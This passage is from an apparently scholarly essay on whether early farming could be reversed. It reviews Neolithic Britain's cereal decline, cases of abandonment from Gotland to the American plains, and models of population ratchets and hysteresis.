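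Capel Eithin, on Anglesey, is the exception. Its cereals were mostly naked barley, a type whose grain comes free of its husk, and 91 per cent of them came from two pits. Nobody has dated them directly, so they could be the remains of a Late Neolithic crop or later contamination like the grains at Harlington. Treasure and colleagues conclude that cereals became less important in the later Neolithic, but not that people abandoned them. The Welsh evidence supports only a decline, and the same is probably true of the evidence from the Scottish mainland. The case for a complete break is stronger in southern England.

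### What people gave up and what they kept

People in Late Neolithic Britain gave up all or most of their crops, but they did not return to foraging. They still kept cattle and pigs, and animals are prominent among the dated food remains. If meat and milk from their herds supplied most of their food, they still practised agriculture in the sense used here. We don't know whether the herds supplied that much, because we can't work out each food's share of the diet from counts of bones and nutshells.

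How large a change this was also depends on how much grain people had eaten before. Stevens and Fuller point out that grindstones are rare on British Neolithic sites, teeth from the period show little decay, and the mainland has no storage pits or other obvious granaries just before 3350 BC. They suggest that people may have cooked whole grain with wild plants and eaten it as a seasonal food.

Manure raises the proportion of nitrogen-15, a heavier form of nitrogen, in soil and the crops grown in it. Treasure and colleagues measured this proportion in 51 grains from four Early Neolithic sites in Wales. Of the 44 grains of emmer wheat, 40 fell in the range expected for fields with little or no manure. These farmers seem to have put less work into their fields than farmers in some other parts of Britain and Europe.

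The less people had depended on cereals, the less their disappearance counts against the trap narrative, because people could have dropped a minor food without changing much else. But ScARF argues that cereals probably played a pivotal role in society and the economy from the beginning of the Scottish Neolithic. Treasure and colleagues also think cereals mattered in Early Neolithic Wales, because some grain turns up consistently even though large finds are rare.

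The period from 3300 to 1500 BC also includes two populations. The descendants of the first farmers gave up cereals. Cereals began to reappear in small amounts around 2450 BC, when Beaker migrants were arriving. The migrants replaced most of the earlier population, so there is little sign that the people who gave up cereals ever took them up again on a large scale. The newcomers grew few cereals for most of the next thousand years, and their descendants began growing far more after 1500 BC. So only the first eight or nine centuries were a reversal, after which a new population was slow to take up crops.

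### How many people were left?

Bevan and colleagues combined more than 30,000 dates on bone, wood and seeds from all periods to estimate how the population changed. The curve climbs by more than 1 per cent a year after 4000 BC, which they think is too fast for births alone and must partly reflect migration from the continent. It falls between about 3500 and 3000 BC in all four regions they examined, then recovers slowly to a new peak around 2000 BC. The curve also drops at the time of the Great Famine and the Black Death, which suggests that it can reflect real falls in population. Stevens and Fuller both worked on this study, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier paper.

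Stevens and Fuller estimate that the mainland population fell to about a quarter of its previous level. They based this figure on the same dated plant remains they used to trace the decline in cereals, so we can't use it to work out how much grain or how many nuts each person ate. They note that sums of dates from a wider range of material show a similar fall.

A loss of three quarters of the population need not have felt like a catastrophe. If the decline was spread evenly over 500 years, the population shrank by about 0.3 per cent a year, and a village of 100 people would have lost one person every three or four years. But a series of terrible famines with partial recoveries could produce much the same curve, because radiocarbon dates are too imprecise to separate one famine from the next.

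Either way, the British evidence fits Harari's arithmetic better than his conclusion. He argued that a village that had grown to 110 people could not return to foraging unless some of them volunteered to starve. Britain's population shrank, so the remaining people needed much less food from the same land. A small excess of deaths over births was enough to shrink the population this much over a few centuries, without anyone volunteering to starve.

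### Bad weather, worn-out soil or a taste for herding?

Stevens and Fuller blame the climate. Temperatures dropped between about 3600 and 3350 BC, and parts of Europe became wetter over the next few centuries. Long summer rains reduce the harvest and spoil grain in storage, and mainland farmers seem to have had few stores to see them through a bad year. At Templevanny Lough, in the west of Ireland, sediments record an especially cool and wet spell from 3360 to 3290 BC, when people left the area and the forest grew back completely.

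The change in crops supports this explanation. Barley tolerates cold and stress better than wheat. In Scotland and northern England, all the dated Neolithic wheat comes from the Early Neolithic, and between 3400 BC and the Bronze Age the only dated cereal from mainland Scotland is barley. Farmers struggling with the weather would probably give up wheat first, whereas people who had come to prefer herding would have had no particular reason to keep barley longer.

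But weather alone cannot explain where people stopped growing crops. The Scottish islands were colder than southern England, yet islanders grew more barley as the climate worsened. Nor does weather explain why cereals stayed rare for so long. Warmer conditions returned around 3200 BC, but mainland farmers went back to crops only briefly, if at all. Stevens and Fuller acknowledge that the outcome of a change in climate depends as much on culture as on the severity of the change. They think islanders responded to poor harvests by investing more in barley and storage, while people in the south moved around more and ate a wider range of wild foods.

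Exhausted soil is the main rival explanation. In *Neolithic population crash in northwest Europe associated with agricultural crisis* (2019), Colledge, Conolly and colleagues compared crops and weeds from sites dating to before, during and after the fall in population. They found that cereal production decreased as the population did, and linked this to a shift towards less fertile soils. The low levels of manure in Wales would fit, since each harvest removes nutrients that farmers must replace. Stevens and Fuller object that cultivation did not necessarily exhaust the soil in long-running experiments, and that severe erosion generally appears only from the Bronze Age. Colledge and colleagues show that poorer soils and smaller harvests went together, but not whether farmers had worn out their best land or had moved onto worse land for other reasons.

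Bevan and colleagues argue that an outside cause is more likely, because all four regions declined at about the same time. Farmers in Ireland and Kent would be unlikely to exhaust their soils in the same few centuries unless they had started at about the same time and farmed in the same way, which to some extent they had. Bevan and colleagues accept that both processes may have been at work.

A preference for herding is harder to test, because people may come to prefer what they have been forced to do. Herding needs more land per person than growing crops, and land was plentiful once the population had fallen. A family that had turned to cattle and hazelnuts after a run of bad harvests might have seen no reason to go back to ploughing and weeding when the weather improved. If bad climate began the change and preference maintained it, that would explain why cereals didn't recover after 3200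 BC. No one has yet found a way to separate the effects of climate and preference in the evidence.

### Did the builders of Stonehenge choose to stop?

Britain is one of the boldest examples in *The Dawn of Everything*. Graeber and Wengrow write that the people who built Stonehenge were "not farmers, or not in the usual sense". Their ancestors had adopted farming from the continent, but from about 3300 BC they gave up cereals and made hazelnuts their staple plant food. They kept their pigs and cattle and feasted on them at Durrington Walls in winter. Graeber and Wengrow find it hard to imagine that giving up farming could have been "anything but a self-conscious decision", since there is no sign that another people displaced the farmers or that foragers forced them to abandon their crops. They conclude that the inhabitants "collectively decided that they preferred to live another way".

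They are right that the large change in ancestry came much later, so this was a reversal and not a replacement. But they rule out only conquest and displacement, then treat a collective decision as the only remaining possibility. The passage does not mention the climate or a falling population, though both are in the abstract of *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, the paper they cite for the rejection of cereals.

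Graeber and Wengrow point to Stonehenge to show how people might have made such a decision. People brought some of its stones from Wales and drove many of the animals eaten at Durrington Walls from distant parts of Britain, so communities far apart must have been able to coordinate. But the earliest burials at Stonehenge date from around 3000 BC, about three centuries after cereals began to disappear. Coordination in the third millennium BC is weak evidence that anyone coordinated a change of diet in the fourth. The decline also took several centuries on the Scottish mainland and reversed on the islands, which looks more like many households and villages responding separately than like one decision for the whole country.

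Even if the shift away from cereals came about through many small decisions, people were still making choices. After a wet summer, a family had to choose whether to sow again, switch to barley or rely on its cattle, and the contrast between the islands and the south suggests that people in difficulty had more than one option. The timing could provide stronger evidence of choice. Stevens and Fuller think that people began to rely less on cereals around 3650 BC, while the population was still growing, and that the population fell sharply only after 3350 BC. If so, people were turning away from crops before the population fell. But Colledge and colleagues date the end of population growth in north-west Europe to about 3600 BC, and Bevan and colleagues date the decline in Britain and Ireland from about 3500 BC. On those dates, the gap between the shift away from cereals and the change in population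 is short enough that a small error in either curve could remove it.

The builders of Stonehenge are the least likely to have chosen to give up cereals. By 3000 BC, roughly twelve generations had passed since cereals began to disappear, and most people in southern England had probably never grown any. Harari argued that farmers could not go back to foraging partly because nobody remembered living differently. The same would have been true of herders whose families had not sown a field for 300 years.

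## Where else was farming abandoned, and was it by choice?

Britain was not the only place where farming shrank or vanished. The cases fall into four classes, according to what happened:

- Choice: people who could have carried on farming gave up all or part of it because they preferred another way of life.
- Environmental limit: people moved to a place where their crops would not grow, or the climate changed until the crops failed where they were.
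- Collapse: hunger, disease, war or emigration broke up the farming population.
- Replacement: people of other descent who did not farm took the farmers' place.

Only cases where people chose to give up farming contradict Harari outright. Where the environment set the limit, people managed to live without crops, but they could not have kept growing them. After a collapse, the survivors may still farm but plant fewer fields. Replacement is not a reversal. Many cases belong to more than one class. For example, a drought can kill some farmers, drive others away and leave the rest to live by hunting.

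### Collapse in central Europe

The Linear Pottery people spread across central Europe from about 5500 BC and reached the Paris Basin within 300 to 400 years. They relied on five crop species, including einkorn, emmer and two legumes, while the first farmers of southwest Asia had grown thirteen, according to *New radiocarbon dates point to the early evolution of resilient agriculture*. A blight or a wet summer could therefore ruin much of what a village had planted.

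Around 5000 BC their settlements disappear from the archaeological record, and some of the last ones have mass graves. Curry (2025) reports at least 85 skeletons, most of them without heads, at Vráble in Slovakia. At Talheim in south-west Germany, attackers killed 34 men, women and children and threw them into a pit. The skulls have wounds from stone axes, so a massacre is hard to doubt. The missing heads at Vráble are more ambiguous, because people may have removed them after death as part of a ritual. We also can't infer from a handful of graves how common killing was across half a continent.

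The evidence for a wider collapse comes from summed radiocarbon distributions. In 2013 archaeologists published curves for twelve regions of western Europe, using 7,944 dates. They grouped dates from the same phase of a site so that a heavily dated village would not look like a large population. For each region they simulated 50,000 curves for a steadily growing population, with realistic dating errors, and checked whether the real curve rose or fell more than expected by chance. In ten of the twelve regions the curve rose significantly when farming arrived and later dropped back. Some of the falls were 30 to 60 per cent, about the scale historians estimate for the Black Death. The exceptions were northern Germany and central Germany. Linear Pottery farmers had settled central Germany early and densely.

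This method can show that a population did not grow steadily, but its estimate of the size of a fall depends on how closely the number of dated samples tracks the number of people. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* checked the curves against cemeteries, where a high share of young skeletons suggests a high birth rate. The cemeteries also show growth after farming arrived. The later dip they show is not statistically significant, so this independent evidence supports the growth more strongly than the decline.

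Researchers also disagree about the cause. The study that produced the twelve curves compared them with seven climate records and found no convincing link. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (Kondor, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) simulated the spread of farming villages over a map of the continent. When only the climate varied, the simulated population rose and fell over periods of about 200 years, even when the effect of climate on harvests was doubled. In the radiocarbon data, the typical swing from high to low is larger and takes about 500 years. The simulation produced swings of that size and length once crowded villages could attack their neighbours and victors could go on to attack others.

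That makes war a sufficient explanation, but the result follows partly from how the model works, because in it defeated villages vanish and violence spreads faster where villages are closer together. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024), however, links the same kind of population cycles to solar activity and the climate.

Farming survived the fall in population, whatever caused it. Archaeology's *Germany's Early Neolithic Farmers Diversified Their Crops* (2025) describes a study of charred grain from 72 German sites. Farmers there grew emmer and einkorn until about 4900 BC, then added naked cereals between 4900 and 4500 BC, when the population is supposed to have been at its lowest. *New radiocarbon dates* also reports early barley and Timopheev's wheat in central Europe, and interprets the wider range of crops as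 protection against failed harvests.

Graeber and Wengrow use central Europe as an example of people withdrawing from farming. The population may well have collapsed, and some districts may have emptied, but the farmers who remained responded to a risky way of farming by planting more kinds of crops. Kondor and colleagues' simulation also can't show whether farmers returned to foraging, because each patch of land in it holds either farmers or nobody, and the only way a village can stop farming is to die out.

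### Replacement on Gotland

Farmers of the Funnel Beaker culture arrived in southern Scandinavia around 4000 BC. From about 3300 BC, people who made Pitted Ware pottery lived along the coasts there by fishing and hunting seals. Since the seal hunters appeared after the farmers, archaeologists could reasonably suppose that some farmers had given up farming to fish and hunt. Until recently, some thought that a single population on Gotland, an island in the Baltic, had farmed and foraged at different times of year.

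Ancient DNA ruled this out. *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers* (Fraser, Sanchez-Quinto and colleagues, 2026) compared six people from Gotland's only confirmed Funnel Beaker stone tomb with 19 from three Pitted Ware sites. The people in the tomb descended mainly from farmers, and the Pitted Ware people mainly from Scandinavian foragers. The two groups shared the island for about 500 years, yet the team found no relatives between them, not even distant ones. After about 2700 BC only the Pitted Ware people remained.

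On Gotland, the farmers disappeared and the neighbouring seal hunters stayed. An archaeologist with only pots and animal bones would see farming give way to seal hunting, and might well record a reversal. The main weakness in this evidence is that all the farmers studied come from one tomb, which seems to have belonged to an extended family, and nobody knows how typical that family was.

About 30 per cent of the Pitted Ware people's ancestry, however, came from farmers. Most of the mixing happened after farmers had reached Scandinavia but before the Pitted Ware culture appeared on Gotland, although five of the 19 people had more recent farmer ancestors, whom their families could have met on the island. Some children and grandchildren of farmers therefore lived as foragers. Farming was reversible for them, or for a parent who joined the foragers. We cannot tell whether those people had married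 into a foraging band, run away to it or been captured by it.

People also moved from foraging to farming. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* describes Dragsholm Man, who lived between about 4000 and 3700 BC. He descended from local foragers, but he ate like a farmer and was buried with a farmer's grave goods. To identify a reversal, researchers need to show that people descended from farmers and no longer ate what farmers ate.

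There are signs that some foragers on Gotland took up parts of farming after the Funnel Beaker farmers had gone. Later Pitted Ware sites there contain grindstones and the bones of domesticated animals.

### Did plague end the farming communities?

The Funnel Beaker culture ended during the Neolithic decline, a fall in population across much of northern Europe between about 3300 and 2900 BC. In *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (2024), Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues looked for disease in the DNA of 108 people, nearly all from stone tombs in Sweden. At least 17 per cent had plague when they died. Plague reached these communities three separate times over about 120 years.

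So plague was common among these farmers just as their society was ending. This doesn't show that plague ended it, because nobody knows how deadly the early strains were, and the community may have been shrinking for other reasons. Foragers caught plague too. Fraser and colleagues found traces of it in both populations on Gotland, and *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* reports it in 18 of 46 foragers from Siberia, so a family that left its fields for the coast would not necessarily have escaped the disease.

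The Paris Basin lost its population at about the same time, but there a group of mostly different ancestry later took its place. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026), in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, sequenced 132 genomes from a collective tomb at Bury, north of Paris. People used the tomb in two phases, around 3200–3100 BC and again in the third millennium BC. The researchers found no relatives linking the phases. The later group got more than 80 per cent of its ancestry from a population related to the farmers of Iberia. Simulations ruled out complete continuity between the two groups, but not some mixing. Pollen shows that forest grew back between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it does when people abandon fields and pasture.

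Plague is a less likely cause here, since only three of the 74 people from the first phase (4 per cent) carried it, compared with 28 per cent at one of the Swedish tombs. But an unusual number of the dead from that phase were young, which could reflect an epidemic, a famine or a war, or simply a fast-growing population with many children.

In most of north-western Europe, land that farmers lost went to other food producers. Farmers from the south moved into the Paris Basin, and people of steppe descent, who kept livestock, replaced the farmers of Scandinavia about 4,700 years ago. Gotland was unusual because foragers outlasted the farmers there.

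### Maize in the Southwest and the Great Basin

The most famous abandonment in the American Southwest was a migration. Ancestral Pueblo farmers built the cliff dwellings of Mesa Verde in the Four Corners area, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. By about AD 1285 they had left the whole area. Tree rings show a severe drought from 1276 to 1299, and there was also war. At Sand Canyon Pueblo in Colorado, which attackers destroyed around 1280, the archaeologist Kristin Kuckelman found that the villagers had turned from maize and domesticated turkey to wild plants and game in their last years. This was a reversal of a kind, but it seems the villagers made it because their crops had failed and they were hungry.

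Drought alone does not explain why everybody left. Robert Axtell and colleagues simulated households farming year by year in Long House Valley, Arizona, and found that the valley could still have fed a smaller population after 1300, yet the real valley emptied completely. People who could have stayed chose to leave, probably because their neighbours were leaving or because they hoped for safer land and better rain. They moved to places such as the Rio Grande valley and the Hopi mesas and kept growing maize there, as their descendants still do.

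Further south, around modern Phoenix, the Hohokam watered their fields from some of the largest canal systems in ancient North America. The canals fell out of use by about 1450. The O'odham, who lived in the area when Europeans arrived and regard the Hohokam as their ancestors, farmed on a smaller scale and gathered a good deal of wild food, including cactus fruit and mesquite pods. Bharucha and Pretty (2010), in *The roles and values of wild foods in agricultural systems*, point out that the Hohokam had hunted and gathered as well as irrigated. If the O'odham descend from them, they cut back on farming without having to learn a new way of life. The cause may have been floods, salty soil, disease or the failure of whatever authority had organised work on the canals. This is therefore good evidence that partial reversal was possible, but not that people wanted it.

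The Fremont, who lived mainly in Utah, went much further. They grew maize, beans and squash from the early centuries AD, as a staple in some places and a supplement to wild food in others. By about 1300, nearly all maize farming in the region had ended. When Europeans arrived, most of the inhabitants were foragers who spoke Numic languages, a family that includes Ute, Shoshone and Paiute.

There are three main accounts of what happened:

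1. Drought or a loss of summer rain made maize unreliable, and the Fremont went back to foraging.
2. The Fremont moved away, perhaps to join farmers further south.
3. Numic-speaking foragers spread from eastern California and displaced them.

The third account began with the linguist Sydney Lamb, who argued in 1958 that the Numic languages are too alike to have been spread across the Great Basin for much more than a thousand years. Robert Bettinger and Martin Baumhoff later suggested that foragers could have won because Numic speakers worked hard at gathering and grinding small seeds, which let them support more people on the same dry land than groups who relied more on large game. This is Diamond's argument about competition, but with the foragers winning, in a region where maize crops often failed.

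Human bones from the marshes around the Great Salt Lake support the first account, at least locally. Joan Coltrain and Steven Leavitt measured carbon isotopes in skeletons there and found that some people had eaten a lot of maize and others very little. In burials later than about AD 1150, the signature of maize largely disappears, which suggests that people had stayed in the marshes but stopped eating the crop. The change would have been easy, since the marshes were full of fish, waterfowl and edible plants, and some of their neighbours had always lived mostly on these.

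If Numic speakers arrived after 1150, reversal came before replacement. Mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, suggests that the Fremont and later Numic speakers were different populations, but the samples are small. The date of the Numic arrival is also uncertain, because languages leave no remains and mobile foragers leave few. The Great Salt Lake is a fairly strong case of people giving up maize, during a period of drought but with good wild food available. For the rest of Utah, the evidence does not yet distinguish between the three accounts.

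Farming did not disappear entirely among the Numic speakers either. Spanish travellers in 1776 saw irrigated maize fields belonging to Southern Paiute people in south-west Utah.

### The Moriori

The Chatham Islands lie about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Polynesians settled them around AD 1500, probably from New Zealand, and their descendants are the Moriori, whose language is close to Māori. The Moriori's more distant ancestors were certainly farmers, since Polynesians had carried taro, yams and other tropical crops across the Pacific. These crops could not grow in the cold, windy climate of the Chathams, so the Moriori lived on seals, fish, shellfish, seabirds and fern root.

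This is as clear a reversal as there is, and Diamond himself tells the story in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. It is also a clear case of an environmental limit. The settlers may have chosen to sail, but once they arrived they could not choose to grow sweet potatoes instead of hunting seals. The break may also have been less sudden than it looks. Sweet potato would not grow reliably in southern New Zealand either, and Māori there lived largely by foraging. If the settlers came from the south, they had already given up most gardening before they left.

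The Moriori did keep one kind of cultivation. They planted groves of karaka, a tree from New Zealand whose kernels are edible after long cooking and soaking, and looked after them for generations. By the definitions used here, they practised cultivation but not agriculture.

About 2,000 Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands when a British ship arrived in 1791. In 1835 some 900 Māori from the North Island invaded, killed several hundred Moriori and enslaved the rest. The invaders brought farming back to the islands with a new crop, the potato, which came from the Andes and does well in a cool climate. They made their captives work in the fields.

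### The Mlabri

The Mlabri are a few hundred people in the forests of northern Thailand and neighbouring Laos. Until the late twentieth century they lived by hunting and gathering and moved camp every few days. In *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* (2005), the geneticist Hiroki Oota and colleagues argued that their ancestors had been farmers.

Researchers found that every Mlabri person they tested had the same mitochondrial DNA sequence, which is extraordinary even for a small group. The Y chromosome and the rest of the genome also varied very little. They concluded that a tiny number of people, perhaps including only one woman, founded the group 500 to 800 years ago. Long-isolated foragers usually have some old lineages that their farming neighbours lack, but the Mlabri did not. Their language also belongs to the same family as those of nearby farmers, including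 the Tin. In one Tin tradition, villagers expelled two children and sent them downriver on a raft. The children escaped into the forest and became the first Mlabri.

The genetic evidence that a very small group founded the population recently is strong. The inference that these founders came from farmers is weaker, as critics of the study objected. An old foraging band that had shrunk to a few survivors would also have lost nearly all its genetic variation, and foragers who had long lived near farmers could have adopted the farmers' language. The Tin may also have depended less on farming 800 years ago than they do now.

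Outsiders have made this sort of inference too easily before. Bharucha and Pretty recall that the archaeologist Donald Lathrap described foragers in the Amazon as the "wreckage" of former farming societies. They doubt that foraging must be either a stage before farming or a decline from it, because so many peoples combine it with growing food. Some Amazonian foragers may well have had farming ancestors who fled from war or slavery, but showing this requires evidence for each group.

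If the Tin tradition preserves a real event, the founders of the Mlabri did not choose to leave their village. Their descendants seem to have had a choice, since they lived near farmers for centuries and stayed in the forest. Many Mlabri have now settled, and some work in other people's fields, partly because loggers and farmers have cleared much of the forest.

### Farmers who took up the horse

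The strongest case for choice comes from the northern plains of North America. Graeber and Wengrow use the Cheyenne and the Crow to show that people could change their political system with the seasons, and mention that many plains peoples had once farmed. In the eighteenth century, some Cheyenne still grew maize and lived in earth-lodge villages in what is now North Dakota. The Crow had separated from the Hidatsa, who farmed along the Missouri River. After horses spread north from Spanish settlements, mounted hunters could follow the bison all year, and both peoples gave up growing food. The Crow kept planting tobacco for ceremonies.

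We can compare the Crow with similar peoples who kept farming, a comparison we lack for prehistoric Europe. The Hidatsa, the Mandan and the Arikara also had horses, knew the same country and crops, and faced similar options, but unlike the Crow they chose to stay in their villages and keep farming. The climate cannot have forced the Crow to abandon maize if their relatives on the Missouri were still harvesting it.

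The Cheyenne made this choice partly under pressure. Enemies with guns were pushing them west, and Ojibwe attackers burned a Cheyenne village. Smallpox later made village life more dangerous, since it spread fastest where people lived close together. The Cheyenne could also give up farming partly because the Hidatsa and Mandan still farmed along the Missouri and traded them maize for meat and hides.

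These peoples took up a new way of life rather than returning to an earlier one. It depended on the horse, a domesticated animal from Eurasia, without which few people could have lived from bison alone. The horse gave the Crow an option that no earlier generation had, whereas Harari's villagers had only farming and the foraging their ancestors had known. The new way of life lasted about 150 years. Commercial hunters had nearly exterminated the bison by the 1880s, and the United States government confined the survivors of these peoples to reservations and pressed them to farm.

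### How often did farming come back?

| Place | What happened | Strength of the evidence | Later farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Europe, after 5000 BC | Collapse | Moderate for the fall in population, strong for continued farming | Never stopped |
| Mainland Britain, after 3300 BC | Crops reduced or abandoned, cause disputed | Strong for the decline, weak for choice | Crops common again after 1500 BC, among descendants of newcomers |
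| Paris Basin, around 3000 BC | Collapse, then arrival of other farmers | Strong | Resumed by newcomers |
| Gotland, after 2700 BC | Replacement of farmers by foragers | Strong, but from one farmers' tomb | Some elements taken up by foragers |
| Great Salt Lake, after AD 1150 | Reversal during drought, perhaps followed by replacement | Fairly strong for the change in diet | Returned with settlers in the nineteenth century |
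| Four Corners, by AD 1285 | Emigration of farmers | Strong | Continued elsewhere |
| Chatham Islands, from about AD 1500 | Environmental limit | Strong | Potatoes, on a large scale after the conquest of 1835 |
| Mlabri, perhaps 500–800 years ago | Possible reversal after an expulsion | Weak for farming ancestors | Many settled since the late twentieth century |
| Northern plains, eighteenth century | Choice, under pressure from enemies | Strong | Imposed on reservations |

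Of these cases, only the northern plains offer strong evidence that people chose to give up farming, and even there war influenced the decision. The evidence for choice is next strongest at the Great Salt Lake, where people had attractive wild food and had always used it, though the timing suggests that drought also played a part. The Chathams and perhaps the Mlabri show that the descendants of farmers could live without crops for centuries, which is more than Harari's account leads one to expect. Central Europe and the Paris Basin show only that farming communities could fail.

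The people who gave up farming most completely were few or had a great deal of land. Lenton and Scheffer (2024) argue in *Spread of the cycles* that a change to farming could be undone as long as the surrounding wild food could still support everyone, and these cases fit that argument. None of them involves a dense farming population returning to foraging on the same land without first losing most of its people.

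Farming came back to nearly every place that lost it, but seldom because the people who had given it up changed their minds. Newcomers brought it to Britain and the Paris Basin, an invading army brought it to the Chathams, and a government forced it on the plains. Its return to so many places is not very surprising, because farmers now occupy most land that will grow a crop, so almost any place where people stopped farming more than a few centuries ago was bound to be farmed again.

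## If farming could be reversed, why did it become permanent?

By 1800 nearly everyone in the world depended on farming, although farmers in Britain, Utah and elsewhere had earlier given up most or all of their crops. Scheidel does not dispute these reversals, but he thinks the outcome matters more: "Even a trap that was slow in closing was, in the end, a trap." He adds that Graeber and Wengrow make the idea that planting a seed was a point of no return sound exaggerated, but that it is true in the end.

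### Does it matter that the trap closed slowly?

Scheidel points to what happened later in the regions where farming began. Graeber and Wengrow count 15 to 20 places where people domesticated plants or animals independently, and stress that none of them went in a straight line from growing food to forming a state. Scheidel replies that the path could be straight and still very long. The earliest large-scale societies arose in the Middle East, South Asia, northern China, Mesoamerica and western South America, followed much later by the western Sudan. Domestication had begun early in all of these places.

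Regions that domesticated plants early but had no such societies grew different crops. The bananas, yams and taro of New Guinea and the manioc of Amazonia were hard to store or seize, and the native crops of eastern North America were not very productive. Scheidel argues that cities and states followed within a few thousand years wherever people domesticated useful crops that kept well.

The Casarabe towns of Bolivia fit this rule, because large settlements appeared in Amazonia among people who grew maize, a grain that can be stored. But the rule is based on a small number of regions, Scheidel needs several reasons to explain the exceptions, and "a few thousand years" is long enough to make the rule easy to satisfy. The rule is also about states, and farmers without rulers could still be unable to give up their crops. The date of a region's first state therefore does not show when its villagers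 lost the option of living on wild food.

At the end of their second chapter on farming, Graeber and Wengrow imagine a sceptic who objects that the first steps towards agriculture matter less than its long-term effects. The sceptic points out that food producers had occupied nearly all of Eurasia by 500 BC. The sceptic adds that only farming could have raised the world's population from perhaps 5 million at the start of the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago, to 900 million by 1800. Graeber and Wengrow call such questions reasonable, but they answer that "you can't simply jump from the beginning of the story to the end" and assume you know what happened in between.

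They are warning against teleology, which means explaining events by their eventual outcome. Anyone who knows that barley later fed cities is tempted to see a village of 8500 BC as a city in the making, although its inhabitants may have been more interested in fishing. Scheidel partly agrees. He argues that some foragers must have been on the verge of farming, since otherwise nobody would have become a farmer, but he concedes that we cannot tell how close any particular group was without knowing the future.

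Graeber and Wengrow weaken their own case in the same passage. They write that farming had "explosive growth potential", especially once people combined livestock with cereals, which is most of what Scheidel needs for his argument. They also describe early farming as "an economy of deprivation" that people took up where wild food was scarcest, which is hard to reconcile with their view that early farmers had plenty of wild food to fall back on.

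Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish single villages from humanity as a whole. Both sides accept that a village in the first few thousand years could often move in and out of farming, and that farming became permanent for humanity. They still disagree about whether the early freedom affected the outcome. During the 3,000 years before farming became permanent, about 120 generations could have given it up, and "trap" is the wrong word for their situation. But people in many regions independently went from growing a few crops to depending on them, so the outcome was probably not an accident. That favours Scheidel, but it doesn't explain why people could no longer give up farming.

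### Why farming spread when foraging did not

*Foraging and farming as niche construction* (Rowley-Conwy and Layton, 2011) compares how stable the two ways of life were. Niche construction means that living things change their surroundings, and so change the conditions they live under. Foragers do this by burning vegetation to encourage useful species, concentrating wild plants into stands, or cultivating on a small scale. Rowley-Conwy and Layton argue that many of these arrangements can continue indefinitely because forager populations are usually stable. When one breaks down, it usually turns into another kind of foraging.

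Rowley-Conwy and Layton treat the Near East as an exception. In their account, the last foragers there lived at fairly high densities, and their way of life was stable until abrupt climate change upset it. They then became farmers without intending to, because some of the wild plants and animals around them happened to have genes and behaviour that suited domestication. People could take this new way of life elsewhere, and a huge increase in population carried it across much of the Old World. Rowley-Conwy and Layton accept that farming came close to stability in some areas for a time, but they see little in the last 11,000 years to suggest that agriculture is a good way to achieve stable populations or politics.

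Farming was less stable than foraging, and this instability helps to explain why it became permanent. A growing farming population sends people into the next valley, while a forager population that stays the same size has no need to expand. If one farming settlement fails, others are left to reoccupy the land. The population of central Europe fell after 5000 BC, but enough farming villages survived to carry on with a wider range of crops.

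The comparison assumes that forager numbers were stable, which is difficult to check. Diamond thought they were slowly growing at the end of the ice age. Lenton and Scheffer report that comparisons of recorded foraging societies show no sign of population and technology driving each other upwards, and suggest that the supply of wild food held growth back. But most recorded foragers lived in places that farmers did not want, and foragers on rich coasts and rivers before farming may have behaved differently.

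### The first switch to farming

In *Spread of the cycles*, Lenton and Scheffer explain how farming could have been easy to give up at first and very hard later. The first half of their explanation comes from the economist Jacob Weisdorf, whose *From Foraging to Farming* (2003) showed that nearly all economic theories of early farming fit one simple model.

The model compares how much food an additional worker would produce by foraging and by farming. While there is empty land, an additional forager can move to a new area and gather as much as everyone else. Once the land is full, each additional forager adds less than the one before. Land suitable for crops is still abundant, so each additional farmer produces about the same amount. Early farming was hard work for a modest return, so at first everyone forages. As the population grows, the next worker would eventually do better by farming.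 From then on, some people farm and others forage, as many societies in Smith's middle ground did.

Three kinds of change can take people to that point:

- Wild food becomes scarcer, for example because the climate gets worse or hunters kill too many animals.
- Farming becomes more productive, perhaps because people learn more about their plants.
- The population grows.

All three can reverse. Drought probably made maize less productive around the Great Salt Lake, horses made hunting far more productive on the northern plains, and the population fell in Britain. In each place people then grew less food or stopped growing it, as we would expect from the model. Lenton and Scheffer likewise cite historical returns to foraging as evidence that the first switch was reversible.

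They think farming became irreversible when there were more people than foraging could feed. Several processes reinforced one another and pushed populations over the limit:

- Settled families could have more children, as Diamond had argued.
- Children could do useful work in the fields, which they can seldom do for foragers.
- Settled people could accumulate possessions, and some of them may have wanted luxury foods.
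- Larger populations produced more inventions, which raised harvests and allowed further growth.

Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimate that the last of these feedbacks, invention, has a gain of about 0.25. On the usual definition of gain, an initial increase of 100 leads to a further 25, then about 6, then fewer than 2, and the total levels off at about 133. Invention alone would have amplified growth by a third without making it run away. Any runaway growth must have come from several processes acting together.

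*The Anthropocene condition* (Ellis 2024) describes a similar feedback that changed people's bodies. Herding made milk available, and adults who could digest it left more descendants. As such people became more common, societies relied more on dairy herds. Ellis calls this kind of process "runaway" but adds that it is "neither inevitable nor inexorably driven in one direction or another". Adapting to a food also doesn't necessarily make people dependent on it, since an adult who can digest milk can still live on fish.

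Weisdorf calls the effect of population growth a ratchet, after the device that lets a wheel turn in only one direction. He is more confident that growth prevented a return to foraging than that it caused the move to farming. Studies of the last foragers' skeletons have not found the signs of poor nutrition that we would expect if hunger had driven people to plant crops. In some places the last foragers were healthier than the first farmers.

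The ratchet works only while the population stays large. In Weisdorf's model, if disease or famine returns the population to its size before farming, people do best by foraging again. For farming to persist after such a fall, something else must have changed.

### A worked example of hysteresis

Hysteresis occurs when a change persists after its cause is removed, because reversing the change requires different conditions from those that produced it. An example with invented numbers shows how farming could produce hysteresis.

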